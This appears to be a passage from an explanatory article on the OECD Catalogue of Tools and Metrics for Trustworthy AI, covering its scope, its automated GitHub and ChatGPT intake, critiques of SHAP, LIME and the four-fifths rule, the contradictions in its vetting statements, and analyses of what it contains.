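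The OECD has also broadened the working group's definition of a tool. It now calls "tools" an umbrella term for "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", and some recent entries barely fit even that definition. In June 2026, the OECD added FlowMS, an AI system that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, and SegMate, a toolkit for applying computer vision to climate change.

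The group would probably have set FlowMS aside in 2020, along with the fraud detectors. Saving water arguably serves the principle on sustainable development, but if that were enough, nearly any useful AI system would qualify, and a user searching for ways to make a system trustworthy would have to sort through them.

It is unclear how strictly the OECD applies the two-year rule. Negotia may have confirmed its entry without changing the 2021 description, or the OECD may have left the entry in place because nobody checked.

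### Metrics, third parties and partners

The project had expanded to include metrics by December 2022, when Perset announced in slides a catalogue of "tools & metrics" with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the metrics are mathematical formulas for measuring properties such as fairness or robustness. A bank that already has its own testing software could look up a formula for comparing error rates between groups without adopting someone else's toolkit.

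Opening the catalogue to third parties also made it easier to fill. A researcher can add a useful toolkit whose maker has never heard of the OECD. But an outsider may not be able to answer the framework's questions about what the tool costs to run and whether its maker still maintains it.

The OECD now lists many partners besides NIST, including the European Commission, the Partnership on AI, a policy institute at the University of Tokyo and a British government collection of case studies on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems work as they should). Students from a technology ethics programme at Duke University also contributed. The list has no dates, so only NIST was clearly involved by the launch.

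Khullar reports in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, began contributing after the catalogue opened. The Hub supplies published standards specifically about AI and adds new ones as they come out. It leaves out drafts and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity. That keeps the catalogue focused, but a company securing an AI system may also need a general cybersecurity standard, and would have to look for it in the Hub's own database.

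### Collecting tools automatically

The 2021 plan depended on people submitting tools. The OECD now also takes them from GitHub, a website where developers publish code. The OECD's software retrieves AI-related projects, keeps those with the most "stars" (which work like bookmarks) and "forks" (copies that other developers make to work on), and submits them to the catalogue as technical tools. The OECD uses ChatGPT to fill in fields such as the relevant AI principles, the life cycle stage and the target users, and the labels are then reviewed.

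The use of ChatGPT almost certainly came after the opening, since OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The OECD may have begun collecting projects from GitHub earlier. Kaye and Dixon's references list two entries each for AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML, one from early 2022 and another dated 9 September 2022. An automatic import could explain the duplicates, but so could two people submitting the same tool.

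The OECD gives two popularity thresholds for the GitHub projects. In one passage it puts them in the 99th percentile for stars and forks, and in another in the 90th percentile for each AI principle. Out of 10,000 projects, the first threshold would admit about 100 and the second about 1,000. The OECD may have changed the rule and updated only one passage.

Popularity is a reasonable first filter, because a widely used toolkit is more likely to have people reporting and fixing its faults, and the OECD couldn't examine every project on GitHub. But stars measure attention, and developers can be enthusiastic about a method that doesn't do what they think it does.

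Automatic labelling avoids the bias of makers describing their own tools, but a GitHub page may not contain details that only a maker would know, such as how much expertise a user needs or which staff should take part.

The OECD collects some metrics in a similar way. It takes them from Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software, and uses ChatGPT to label each metric with the relevant principle and sector.

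### Three disputed methods

In their report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit that campaigns on privacy, Kaye and Dixon tested the decision to describe tools without assessing them. Both belonged to ONE AI, and Dixon had also served on the 2018 expert group. The organisation warned in *New Report*, its announcement of the study, that incomplete or ineffective tools can create "a false sense of confidence".

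They searched the catalogue for three methods that researchers had criticised and found them in 15 entries. Nine used SHAP, three used LIME and three used the US four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring. If an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, US agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

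Some fairness software has turned the 80% threshold into a general test for AI. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, and in June 2023 the head of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned against relying on the threshold alone. It has no particular authority outside American hiring. A Spanish hospital that used it to check a diagnostic model would be applying a number from US employment law, perhaps without knowing it.

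SHAP and LIME are ways of explaining a model's output. SHAP divides a prediction among the factors behind it, using a formula from game theory for splitting a team's winnings. In a model of house prices, for example, it might show that local incomes raised the estimate by 0.92 while the age of the houses lowered it by 0.22. Critics point out that someone has to decide which factors to count separately, and that this choice can change the explanation. In one survey, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately explain what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

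LIME creates random variations on a single case, records the model's output for each and fits a simpler model to the results. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same case can produce two different explanations. For a rejected loan application, the decisive factor might be income in one run and the length of the applicant's credit history in another.

These are real weaknesses, but 15 entries are weaker evidence against the catalogue than they may seem. Kaye and Dixon counted any tool that included one of the methods, even as one option among many. They counted AI Fairness 360 because the documentation for one of its roughly ten algorithms cites research based on the 80% threshold. They counted Data Shapley under SHAP, but it uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to estimate the value of each piece of training data to a model. They also didn't give the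 total number of entries in the catalogue, so the share affected is unknown.

Researchers disagree about the methods too, as Kaye and Dixon acknowledge. The same tool could be suitable for one use and unsuitable for another. A developer who uses SHAP to find out why a model is making strange predictions can test the answer, but an official who uses it to justify refusing someone a benefit can do harm if the explanation is wrong.

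The four-fifths rule is the most convincing of the examples because the problem is so hard for a user to spot. Specialists openly discuss the limits of SHAP, but someone who downloads a fairness toolkit may never learn where its threshold came from. The 2021 form had no field that required the toolkit's maker to mention it.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD's statements about its checks are hard to reconcile. It tells contributors that it will vet their submissions before publishing them, to ensure accuracy and objectivity. Yet it says in its disclaimer that the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries", and in its disclosures that it and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy, completeness or validity of third-party information.

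The Secretariat probably reads the entry but doesn't test the tool. Staff could reject an advertisement, correct a wrong category or ask for a missing link without knowing whether the software works. That would explain the disclaimer but not the promise of accuracy, since an entry can be well written and neutral but still wrong. A visitor who read only about the vetting could easily expect more than the OECD provides.

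Kaye and Dixon wanted the OECD to take on more responsibility, as a gatekeeper for the tools it publishes. They proposed a revised version of the 2021 framework, with these additions among others:

- Context of use: the situations for which the maker designed the tool.
- Validity and reliability: whether the tool does what it is meant to do, and does so consistently.
- Data policy: what happens to users' data, including whether the tool trains on it.
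- Conflicts of interest: who paid for the tool, and whether it promotes a company's products.
- User reviews and ratings.

Their version leaves out the 2021 fields for expected benefits and enforcement mechanisms. Dropping expected benefits makes sense if evidence of validity replaces it, but losing enforcement mechanisms would be a pity, especially for workplace guidelines.

Of the five additions, context of use seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. It would take the OECD almost no work, since a single sentence could tell users that a fairness threshold comes from US hiring law. Disclosing conflicts of interest would be nearly as easy, and the existing question about a contributor's relation to the tool is already a step in that direction.

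Validity is harder to establish. Makers who supply their own evidence can choose their best results, and someone has to judge whether results on one dataset are a good guide to results on another. Kaye and Dixon suggested that international organisations and standards bodies help build the evidence. They also recommended a repeating cycle of planning, testing, checking and improving, borrowed from an international standard for quality management.

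The OECD's current submission form has no separate heading for validity or conflicts of interest.

### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue had 938 tools on 17 July 2025, according to Papademas and colleagues, and has kept growing. In November 2026, the OECD added a register for tracking an organisation's AI systems and agents, and nvTrust, Nvidia's software for proving that a graphics chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

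Transparency was the most common objective among the 938 tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The order is similar to that in the 2020 survey.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. The OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety covers several objectives in the catalogue, so a toolkit that defends a model against attack might appear under robustness rather than digital security. Explainability may also look scarce if contributors or ChatGPT chose "transparency" for tools that serve both objectives.

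Educational tools were the rarest of the three types. Papademas and colleagues think this shows that organisations invest too little in teaching people about AI ethics. They may be right, but the way the OECD collects tools would make educational ones scarce in the catalogue anyway. It gathers technical tools automatically from GitHub, while somebody has to submit a training course by hand. Many courses also never reach an international catalogue because a company or a union runs them only for its own people.

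They also looked more closely at 24 trust and quality marks, which certify that an AI system or an organisation meets certain criteria. The marks were aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and offered much less for regulators or the public sector. Most concentrated on testing and operation, and few covered design or data collection. This is partly because inspectors need a system to examine. But a mark that considers only the finished system can come too late to prevent a bad choice of training data, and Papademas and colleagues recommend adding criteria for the design stage.

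They used the OECD's labels and acknowledge that they did not recode the entries, so their totals include any mistakes by contributors or ChatGPT that the OECD missed. Checking a random sample of the 938 entries against the tools would show how common such mistakes are.
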